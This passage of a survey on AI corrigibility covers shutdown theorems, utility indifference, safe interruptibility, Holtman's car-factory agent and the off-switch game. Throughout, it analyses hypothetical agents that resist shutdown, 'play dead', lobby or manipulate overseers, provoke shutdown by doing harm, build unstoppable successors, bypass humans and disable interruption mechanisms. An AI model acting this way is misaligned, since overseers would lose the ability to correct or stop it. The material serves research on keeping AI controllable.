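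The theorem also requires that no other state closely resemble shutdown. Without this condition, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the new environment adds a standby mode that gives almost no reward and from which the robot has a tiny chance of waking at each step. Every route that used to lead to shutdown now leads to standby. The environment has hardly changed by the measure of similarity, but near-optimal agents never shut down. They go into standby, wait, and eventually start moving again. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead".

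A second theorem covers agents with a fixed policy, such as language models, and needs no reward function. It bounds how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as inputs get further from those used in testing, with distance measured in the model's internal representation of text.

Both guarantees are weaker than they may sound. The permitted change may be too small to be useful in practice, and an agent that resists shutdown for a while still passes if it eventually stops. Giving any agent a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step would satisfy the first definition, with N equal to a million, but nobody would consider that adequate protection.

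### An argument that does not count goals

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that human override hinders almost any goal, without assuming anything about which goals are common. If an agent would achieve X* on average with no chance of an override, the chance of one reduces this to X* − d, where d is the probability of an override times the average loss it causes. For the coffee robot driving straight, X* is 0.81, and if there is a 20 percent chance that the colleague presses the switch, d is 0.162.

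The argument assumes that the goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, that the goal can be achieved without human welfare, and that the agent sees no corrective value in being overridden. If the colleague stops the robot only on runs that would have failed anyway, d is zero. If she then repairs it and the coffee arrives after all, d is negative and the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. Clark admits that with all its conditions stated, the claim is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition. He credits earlier work, including Thornley's shutdown theorems, with the basic result.

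The argument doesn't rely on drawing goals at random, so Gallow's objection to such draws does not affect it. But a positive d does not mean that the agent will act to avoid an override, because it can lose more by doing so than it gains, as the coffee robot would if it jammed the switch at a 5 percent risk of being stopped. Clark concedes this, writing that direction without magnitude yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

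The newer part of his argument concerns agents whose goal really is human welfare. Such an agent can't serve its goal by getting rid of humanity, but it might do so by manipulating the few people who can override it. If the goal adds up the welfare of a million people and ten of them are overseers, harm to those ten barely changes the total. Clark identifies some ways to address this problem. The goal could forbid manipulating even one overseer, or it could count the loss of honest oversight as a harm to everyone. The agent could also expect its overseers to catch its mistakes, so that manipulating them would lose it a benefit that doesn't shrink as the population grows.

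### What follows for one trained agent

The probability that a particular trained agent will resist shutdown depends on what it has learned to pursue, how it generalises, and what it would lose by resisting. None of these theorems gives that probability. If the agent's objective is known, one can work out the best policy directly, as with the coffee robot, and the share of other objectives that favour shutdown is irrelevant.

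If an agent's objective is unknown, the theorems give a reason not to assume that it will accept shutdown just because nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Something in its training or design has to make accepting shutdown a better choice than avoiding it, or stop the agent from comparing the two.

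## Making the agent indifferent to its shutdown button

The simplest way to make a planner accept shutdown is to reward it for shutting down. In *Corrigibility*, however, Soares and colleagues showed that a fixed reward tends to give the agent a reason either to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed or to get it pressed. They then analysed utility indifference, a technique by their co-author Armstrong in which the agent calculates the reward that leaves it nothing to gain by changing the odds of a press. This removes the incentive to interfere with the button, but the resulting agent has two serious faults.

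### The button model

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". At a minimum, a corrigible agent:

- lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- repairs safety measures such as the shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

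A coffee robot that leaves its switch working but calls the colleague away to a meeting would fail the second condition. Shutdown is only a small part of all this, but it is a part that fits into a simple model with three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

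The programmers supply two utility functions. N describes normal operation and may contain mistakes, which is why there is a button. S describes what the agent should do after a press, and ranks shutting down highest. The problem is to combine N and S into one utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
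3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build successors and helper systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

### Why a fixed reward fails in both directions

Suppose the agent receives the value of N if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Its default first action is worth 10 under N and leaves a 0.5 chance of a press. It could instead spend some effort on talking the programmers out of pressing, or on provoking them into it:

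| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Talk the programmers out of it | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke them | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

Talking people out of pressing the button beats the default whenever c is below 7.75, and provoking them into pressing it beats the default whenever c is above 10.25. Provocation is more alarming because people press a shutdown button when an agent does something harmful, which gives an agent that can't reach the button a reason to do harm.

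Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 works in this example, but only because manipulation carries a large penalty. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. As the penalty approaches zero, the only safe reward is 10, which is what the agent could get if nobody pressed the button.

The programmers would have to know that number in advance, and it would have to stay the same. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more under N, so the old reward is too low and the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. After a heavy loss, the same reward would be too high.

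### The correction term

Armstrong's solution is to have the agent recalculate the reward. An early version, according to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, was the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem. In the three-step model, the agent still receives N if nobody presses. If somebody does, it receives S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action a:

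f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected to get without a press, so it loses nothing by being stopped. The second subtracts what it expects to get from S, so it doesn't gain from being stopped either. If shutting down is worth 0 under S, the correction in the example is 10 after the default action and 9 after either manipulation. The default action then scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and both manipulations score 9.

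The agent still obeys the button with the correction in place. By the time it chooses its second action, f is a constant, and adding a constant to every option doesn't change their order. After a press, the agent therefore takes the action S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

The main theorem takes two lines to prove. If nobody presses the button, the agent's expected utility is E[N | no press, a] by definition. If somebody presses it, the expected utility is E[S | press, a] + f(a), and the S terms cancel to leave E[N | no press, a] again. The agent's overall expected utility is therefore the same whatever the chance of a press, so it chooses its first action exactly as an N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

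With this correction, the coffee robot scores driving straight at 0.81 and jamming its switch first at 0.729, however likely the colleague is to stop it, so it leaves the switch alone. It still drives over the plant, because indifference to shutdown doesn't improve the objective it pursues while running.

### The agent pays nothing to stay stoppable

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no use for a button that works. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines halt on a shutdown command takes a little extra effort. Suppose that this effort costs 0.01 under N, and that machines which keep running after a press are worth −1,000 under S:

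| Software | N without a press | S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines halt | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines keep running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the command. Raising the penalty to a million would change nothing, because the correction would rise by the same amount. The same reasoning applies when the agent builds a successor or rewrites its own code, so the design fails the fourth requirement completely. Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign before S in the correction, which makes the correction grow with every loss under S.

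This is hard to repair because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like an N-maximiser until the button is pressed can't also give up some of N to keep its machines stoppable. The programmers also can't tell it to put preserving shutdown above everything else, since it might then use its resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. Someone has to decide how much of N the agent should sacrifice, and the model doesn't specify the amount.

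S is also hard to write. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent told to shut down halfway through constructing a building should stop its machines at once, which might endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which could keep it active for days.

### The agent arranges to be switched off after bad news

The other fault comes from the condition "no press" in the formula. Suppose N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press] is 10. When the coin lands tails and the arm shuts the agent down, the correction also gives the agent 10. Building the arm therefore raises the expected score from 5 to 10 without making heads more likely.

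An agent like this would accept terrible gambles if it could arrange to be switched off whenever it lost. If it couldn't reach its own button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive after a loss, so that people would press it. Conversely, if people tend to press the button when the agent receives news that is very good according to N, perhaps because N is wrong, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency.

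Soares and colleagues thought this fault might be easier to fix than the first, by replacing the condition with some form of counterfactual reasoning. Arbital describes several attempts. One assigns fixed weights, say 25 percent to the cases with a press and 75 percent to the cases without, whatever their real probabilities. If an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit the Earth, this agent commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits and not pressing it otherwise. The asteroid then misses in every case without a press. Those cases still carry 75 percent of the weight, so the agent behaves as if it had deflected the asteroid.

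Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the assumed weight to match the real probability of a press given the chosen action. In the asteroid case, there may be no action that meets this requirement. If the agent assumes that a press is unlikely, its best plan is to press only if the asteroid hits, which makes a press 99 percent likely. If it assumes that a press is 99 percent likely, its best plan is to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1 percent likely. They instead proposed cutting the causal link between the asteroid and the button inside the calculation, so that the agent sees no point in connecting them. Arbital's editors suspected that such an agent would misjudge the real world, where the two can be connected, but had not settled the question.

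### Learners that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied the problem in agents that learn by trial and error, rather than in planners. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the job, outdoor work looks worse than it is, and the robot may learn to stay indoors. The human interruptions cause this bias even though the reward function is correct.

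Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour, as if the agent itself had chosen to stop. They call an agent safely interruptible if the policy it learns still approaches the best one for the uninterrupted task, despite repeated overrides. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how its learning algorithm calculates an action's value.

Suppose that one job pays 1 per step and another pays 0.9, with a discount factor of 0.5. Without interruptions, the first job is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and the second is worth 1.8. The first job leads to a place where, half the time, an operator forces the agent to take an action that pays nothing. Two standard algorithms treat this differently:

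- Q-learning values an action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The best next action is still worth 2, so the first job is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The agent keeps choosing it, however often the operator steps in.
- Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including forced ones. The forced action is worth at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the average over forced and free actions is at most 1.5, and the first job is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. That is less than 1.8, so the agent learns to take the second job, where nobody interrupts it.

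Researchers call Q-learning "off-policy" because it can learn the value of one way of behaving while following another. Sarsa, which is "on-policy", needs only a small change so that, during an interruption, it updates its estimates with the action it would have chosen instead of the one the operator forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being stopped.

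The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. The override must sometimes fail when the operator presses the button so that the agent can keep exploring, though the chance of failure shrinks towards zero. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms, such as those that adjust a policy directly, can be made safe in this way. They also note that scheduled interruptions, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, may need a different solution, since a useful agent should prepare for them.

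*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up on groups of learning agents, objects to newspapers' description of the earlier work as "Google's big red button". It argues that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid a kill switch, rather than installing the switch.

Arbital's deeper criticism is that a Q-learner ignores interruptions because its formula assumes it will always take the best action, so it cannot represent being stopped. A planner that understood how its off switch works would not have this limitation, and could foresee an interruption it had never experienced. The result also doesn't cover agents that can rewrite their own code. It is therefore good evidence about a class of learning algorithms but weak evidence about the capable planners that prompted the concern.

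### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, includes a small test of this problem. An agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. The route passes through a corridor with an interruption tile, where the agent has a 50 percent chance of being stuck until the run ends at step 100. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a detour.

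*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12. An uninterrupted run scores 42 by the direct route and 38 with the detour. An interrupted run scores −100, so the direct route averages −29 and an ordinary reward-maximiser presses the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so their hidden safety score counts only uninterrupted runs, in which the direct route scores 4 points higher.

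Two learning programs each trained for a million steps. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But Rainbow passed only after a small code change that made it learn from the move the environment carried out. When the interruption replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", Rainbow had to record "up". Had it recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left in the corridor often gets it nowhere, and so treated the interruption as part of how the environment works.

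Later tests of language models show that an agent can get a good safety score while misunderstanding the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models from 2025 a text version of the grid without explaining the goal or the tiles. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect safety score of 41.3. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked into it, got stuck and concluded that the object "must have been picked up". GPT-4.1-mini scored −45.9 in runs limited to 50 steps. An agent that never reaches the goal scores about −50, so this result probably reflects failure at the task more than any attitude to interruption.

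### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Koen Holtman returns to planners and tries to repair the 2015 design. He simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can predict everything in its small world. Each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After the sixth step, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay the button press by building nine cars instead of ten and spending the remaining resources on lobbying.

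Without a correction, the agent lobbies if it has any power to do so, and if it has enough power the press never comes. Holtman's correction stops the lobbying at every level of power. At the moment of the press, in whatever state x the world is then in, the agent receives a single payment:

V_N(x) − V_S(x)

V_N(x) is what an agent with the old reward function could still earn from state x, and V_S(x) is the same quantity for the new one. The 2015 correction averages, from before the press, over the cases in which no press happened. Holtman's correction uses the actual state of the world at the time of the press. If the coin has landed tails and the arm presses the button, V_N is 0, the value of carrying on after tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

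This removes the agent's reason to build the arm but gives it no reason to avoid building it. In Holtman's simulation, building the arm uses no resources and comes with a gamble that either doubles production for one step or reduces it to nothing. An agent with the 2015 correction takes the gamble even with a 30 percent chance of winning. Holtman's agent declines at 40 percent, is indifferent at 50 and accepts at 60, which means it also builds the arm. He therefore relies on engineers to ensure that any tampering with the button uses up resources the agent could otherwise use to build cars. If disabling the button raised production by even one percent, the agent would disable it.

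Holtman's other change is to place the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent can alter it or lose it. Soares and colleagues placed the utility function outside the world, where nothing could change it, and Holtman attributes part of their negative result to that choice. In his model, the agent has an incentive to preserve the instructions it will follow after a press, because the balancing term subtracts V_S, the most reward that an agent with intact instructions could get. A successor with altered instructions would get less than V_S, so altering them would lower the agent's total reward.

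The payment does make up for damage to the machinery, however, because broken machines also lower V_S. In one simulation, the equipment for making electric cars will fail at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car's worth of production at step 3 to protect it. The corrected agent doesn't protect the equipment, and after the failure it can't build anything people want. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points that applies before the button is pressed whenever V_S falls below a minimum. With this penalty, the agent protects the equipment. It also chooses a second petrol line that it can stop over one that it can't, when both have the same price.

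The penalty covers only what the shutdown function measures. A helper system that builds petrol engines but never whole cars could keep running after the button is pressed without lowering the score. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer helpers they can stop, because their own plans may change, but he does not prove this.

### What the proof assumes

Holtman proves that his agent acts exactly like one with the normal reward function plus the penalty before the button is pressed, and exactly like one with the shutdown function afterward. The proof assumes that the agent can always keep its reward function intact. To show what can happen if it can't, he adds a cat that appears before step 3 and offers the agent free petrol cars to delete its correction. The agent accepts for six cars and goes back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function, the agent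 holds out for about 5,000 cars. But the penalty also makes it easier to blackmail, because it would give up a few cars to avert even an implausible threat to alter its reward function.

The first version of the proof also assumes that nothing in the world can detect which reward function the agent is running. Without this assumption, the agent can increase the balancing term in its reward through what Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. It builds a device that will wreck electric car production if the device detects an agent running the pure shutdown function. No such agent exists outside the calculation of V_S, so the device never activates, but the calculated V_S falls and the balancing term rises. Holtman found this loophole when he could not complete the proof without the assumption, and he closed it by changing how the agent calculates the two values.

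*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the button with a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function at any time. People then have less need to define a safe shutdown in advance, because they can write the stopping instructions when they know what the agent is doing. The agent plans as if its current reward function will last forever, and it receives a similar compensating reward each time the function changes.

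Holtman compares the indifferent agent to a government office that keeps granting a subsidy under the old rules until the day the policy changes, even if everyone knows the subsidy has failed. The office spends nothing on lobbying to save the policy, but it does waste money. In one simulation, just before the update, the agent halts production to build extra petrol-car machinery that it never uses.

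Some lobbying returns in another case from the same paper. Holtman adds a rule that if the factory keeps building petrol cars for three steps after an update, people will conclude that it is faulty and destroy its petrol equipment. The real agent would switch to electric cars, so this never happens. But the compensating reward depends on an imagined future in which the agent ignores the update and the attack does happen. Delaying the real update postpones the imagined attack and so increases the reward. An agent with moderate power lobbies, and each lobbying step delays the update by 0.4 to 0.8 steps. A weaker agent gains too little from lobbying to do it, and a stronger one could fend off the attack within the imagined future. Holtman finds it encouraging that the problem disappears at high power, but he doubts that it can always be eliminated, even in an agent that meets every formal requirement.

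Indifference has an advantage over a list of forbidden acts because it depends only on the agent's internal calculations. An agent that is still learning about the world can't reliably avoid breaking vases, but *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* describes one that is indifferent to updates from the moment people switch it on. This agent learns a model that predicts the world and computes its plans from that model and an explicit reward function. One could not simply add the compensating reward to a network that had learned to choose actions directly.

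One commenter on Arbital objected that indifference treats only a symptom. On this view, an agent should be corrigible because it recognises that it might be wrong, and an indifferent agent lacks that recognition. It lets people correct it because they have adjusted its objective so that it expects to lose nothing by being corrected, and it values a correction that fixes a terrible mistake no more than one that makes things worse.

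## Making the agent unsure what people want: the off-switch game

An indifferent agent lets people stop it because its objective compensates for whatever it loses. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed an agent that instead expects to gain from being stopped. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what she wants, so it treats her use of the off switch as evidence that its plan was bad. If she is rational, the robot never does worse by letting her decide whether to switch it off. Later researchers have mostly studied how much of this result holds under more realistic assumptions about the person and the robot.

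### Why deferring pays

The robot has a plan that would give the person utility U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- Act at once, bypassing her. She gets U.
- Switch itself off. She gets 0.
- Defer, by announcing the plan and waiting. She either lets the robot go ahead, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

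A rational person lets the plan go ahead exactly when U is at least zero, so deferring gives her U or 0, whichever is larger. For any value of U, that is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. Averaging over the robot's beliefs keeps the order the same:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

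Suppose the office robot is considering clearing away the potted plant on its route. It assigns probability 0.6 to its colleague welcoming this, with utility +10, and 0.4 to her hating it, with utility −10. Acting without asking has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot defers to her, she lets it proceed if she wants the plant removed and otherwise stops it, for a utility of 0, so deferring has an expected utility of 6. The gain of 4 is the expected harm she prevents.

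The gain depends on her decision reflecting what she wants. If she tossed a coin instead, deferring would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their robot can therefore distinguish a person switching it off from a random event, such as lightning, doing so.

The off-switch game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a formal definition in which a person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that encodes the person's goal. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. In the off-switch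 game, θ is U, and the person can only allow the plan or stop it. Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* is based on the same idea of a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from human behaviour.

### Mistakes by the person and certainty in the robot

Now suppose that the colleague makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whatever the plan is worth. Deferring is then worth

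0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts at once, so the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it would. As it learns more about her, its own chance of error falls, and it tolerates fewer mistakes from her:

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
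|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalize the last row by proving that a robot certain of what the person wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. They don't always consider not deferring a fault. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

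A fixed error rate is crude, because people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier choices. For this model, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when deference ends. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers if and only if

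|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, the robot defers up to a noise level of β = 25, which describes someone who gets a ten-point decision wrong about 40 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, a tenth as large, the limit falls to a hundredth of that, β = 0.25, which describes someone who gets even a one-point decision wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

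Agrawal and colleagues also found that robots that each defer when alone may not defer when together. Both still defer if the value of their two actions is the sum of the separate values, but they may not if the actions interact, because the value of each robot's action then depends on what it expects the other to do.

Asking can also burden the person. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lists free feedback among the assumptions the result needs, along with a rational person and a game that the two play only once. In the table, a robot that is 99 percent sure gains 0.1 by asking a perfect judge. If the interruption lowers her payoff by 0.2, the robot acts alone.

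Designers could try to keep the robot deferring by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this, the robot had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that disregards what it has learned about a person is worse at picking a plan to propose to her.

### Carey's counterexamples: the wrong list of preferences

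The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about what the person might want are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single programming error breaks this assumption. A robot can take a safe route, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 depending on her preferences. The two cases are equally likely, and only she knows which is true. Ten percent of robots have a sign error that makes them think the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so these robots take the risky route whatever she tells them.

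Carey then puts an off switch along the risky route. The faulty robot ignores the person's instruction to shut down, because shutting down is worth 0 and it believes that carrying on is worth at least 2. Her instruction could help the robot decide between 2 and 54, but it can't correct the 54, which should have been −50. In one case in twenty, the robot has this error and she has the preference that makes it disastrous, so her average loss from the error is 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the robot isn't worth having, however she gives it orders.

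Astral Codex Ten's 2022 blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a more vivid example. An AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It has good reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but none to ask whether they want the paperclips.

If engineers hard-code Carey's robot to shut down on command, the person can order it to take the safe route and stop it if it takes the risky one anyway. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But if there is a way around the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. Carey also tried compensating the robot for shutting down, as in the indifference design. In his example, this keeps the robot from going around the switch if the detour slightly reduces its reward, but not if the detour slightly increases it. Holtman's factory agent later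 turned out to have the same weakness.

Carey discusses a remedy he credits to Milli and colleagues, in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and checks whether its model of the person predicts them. A robot with the sign error would probably fail this test, because its faulty model predicts that she will never recommend the safe route. Carey replies that a robot protected against some kinds of error is still incorrigible with respect to the others. He would rather rely on one small, verified piece of code to carry out shutdown than on all of the robot's beliefs being right.

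### A robot that knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep her perfectly rational. In their main example, she wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

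| Her system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running it would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth 2, so she agrees. The pair therefore averages 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any question is about modern code, and she agrees only when the version is 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, which is higher than for any other pair of policies. The assistant's best policy here is therefore to bypass a perfectly rational person when the code is legacy, even though they both want the same thing.

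Giving her more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant, there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| Her system | Run type A | Run type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant to always ask, which gives an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the pair can avoid the −5 case and run the code in every other case, for an average of 4/3. To do this, the assistant has to run type A without asking, so that a question always means type B. If it still asked every time, they would average only 7/6.

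Better communication doesn't reliably make the assistant defer either. If it can tell the human everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always deferring. But Garber and colleagues show that when it can send only a few different messages, adding one more possible message can take it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues argue that the assistant's shortcuts can harm the person, even though they serve her payoffs by construction, because a payoff function may leave out part of what she wants. In that case, the assistant is bypassing her to maximise an incomplete score. They leave open how often such situations arise outside their examples.

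Their most general result, which may matter more, is that if either party knows everything the other knows, that party can make all the decisions without any loss. In the original game, the only thing the person knows that the robot doesn't is what she wants. Once the robot has learned that, it no longer needs to ask her.

### Neth's doubts about learning and signals

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the theorem's assumptions about the robot's reasoning. The proof closely resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Some agents that give extra weight to the worst case prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead them. Exact updating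 is also computationally intractable in general, so a real robot would only approximate it and would have reason to doubt its own updates. Neth argues that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a robot would refuse to ask.

His other objection is that even a small chance of a misleading answer can lead an agent to act without asking. In his example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that her utility from it is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2 percent. Her answer might mislead him because she lies or deceives herself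 about what she wants, or because he mishears her.

The example also shows that an agent can value information about what people want without letting them decide. At an error rate of 2 percent, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, provided that it can still book the hotel after she says no. Rob would book it even though her refusal is probably genuine, because booking leaves her only 5 worse off on average if the refusal is genuine and 45 better off on average if it is a mistake.

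A referee objected that if Rob has good reason to distrust the answer, it shouldn't defer. Neth accepts this when Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game appealed to people who doubted that anyone could write down the right reward function, and writing down the right starting beliefs about human preferences is presumably just as hard. When signals are misleading, those beliefs determine whether Rob lets itself be stopped.

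### People who choose inconsistently

The robot's beliefs have to come from somewhere. In Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the person first sends the robot a record of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the record to estimate her utility function and then decides whether to make a new recipe, stick with the old one or defer. She is boundedly rational, which here means that she chooses reliably between very different recipes and almost at random between recipes she likes about equally. The results broadly agree with those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues:

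| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational person | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the uncertainty outweighs her errors |

If sending messages costs her something, a certain robot doesn't defer even to a rational person.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, by any of three methods, sometimes deferred. They conclude that designers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty. They also count every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is too broad, because a robot that cooks a new risotto without asking has not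 necessarily disabled its switch.

Sometimes a person has no ranking of her options. She may care about both taste and health and be unable to say which of two recipes is better overall. A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), points out that if she has to pick one, she may pick the other next time. The robot will take the reversal for a mistake, which weakens its reason to defer to her. People who compare pairs of language model answers to provide training data usually face this kind of forced choice. The remedy is to let people say they can't compare the options, and to give the robot a model of preferences that allows that answer.

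### What defenders can repair

Some failures come from a poor model of why people act as they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape from four blocks. Only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. Two blocks are already stacked. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other shape needs the next block at the side.

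Suppose the robot starts out 75 percent sure that she wants the L, but she actually wants the other shape. She puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes she is working as if alone, it expects her to make this move every time she wants the other shape and half the time she wants the L. Its belief in the other shape rises only from 25 to 40 percent, so it puts the last block on top and completes the L. It would also have completed the L if she had put her block on top, so she has no move that stops it.

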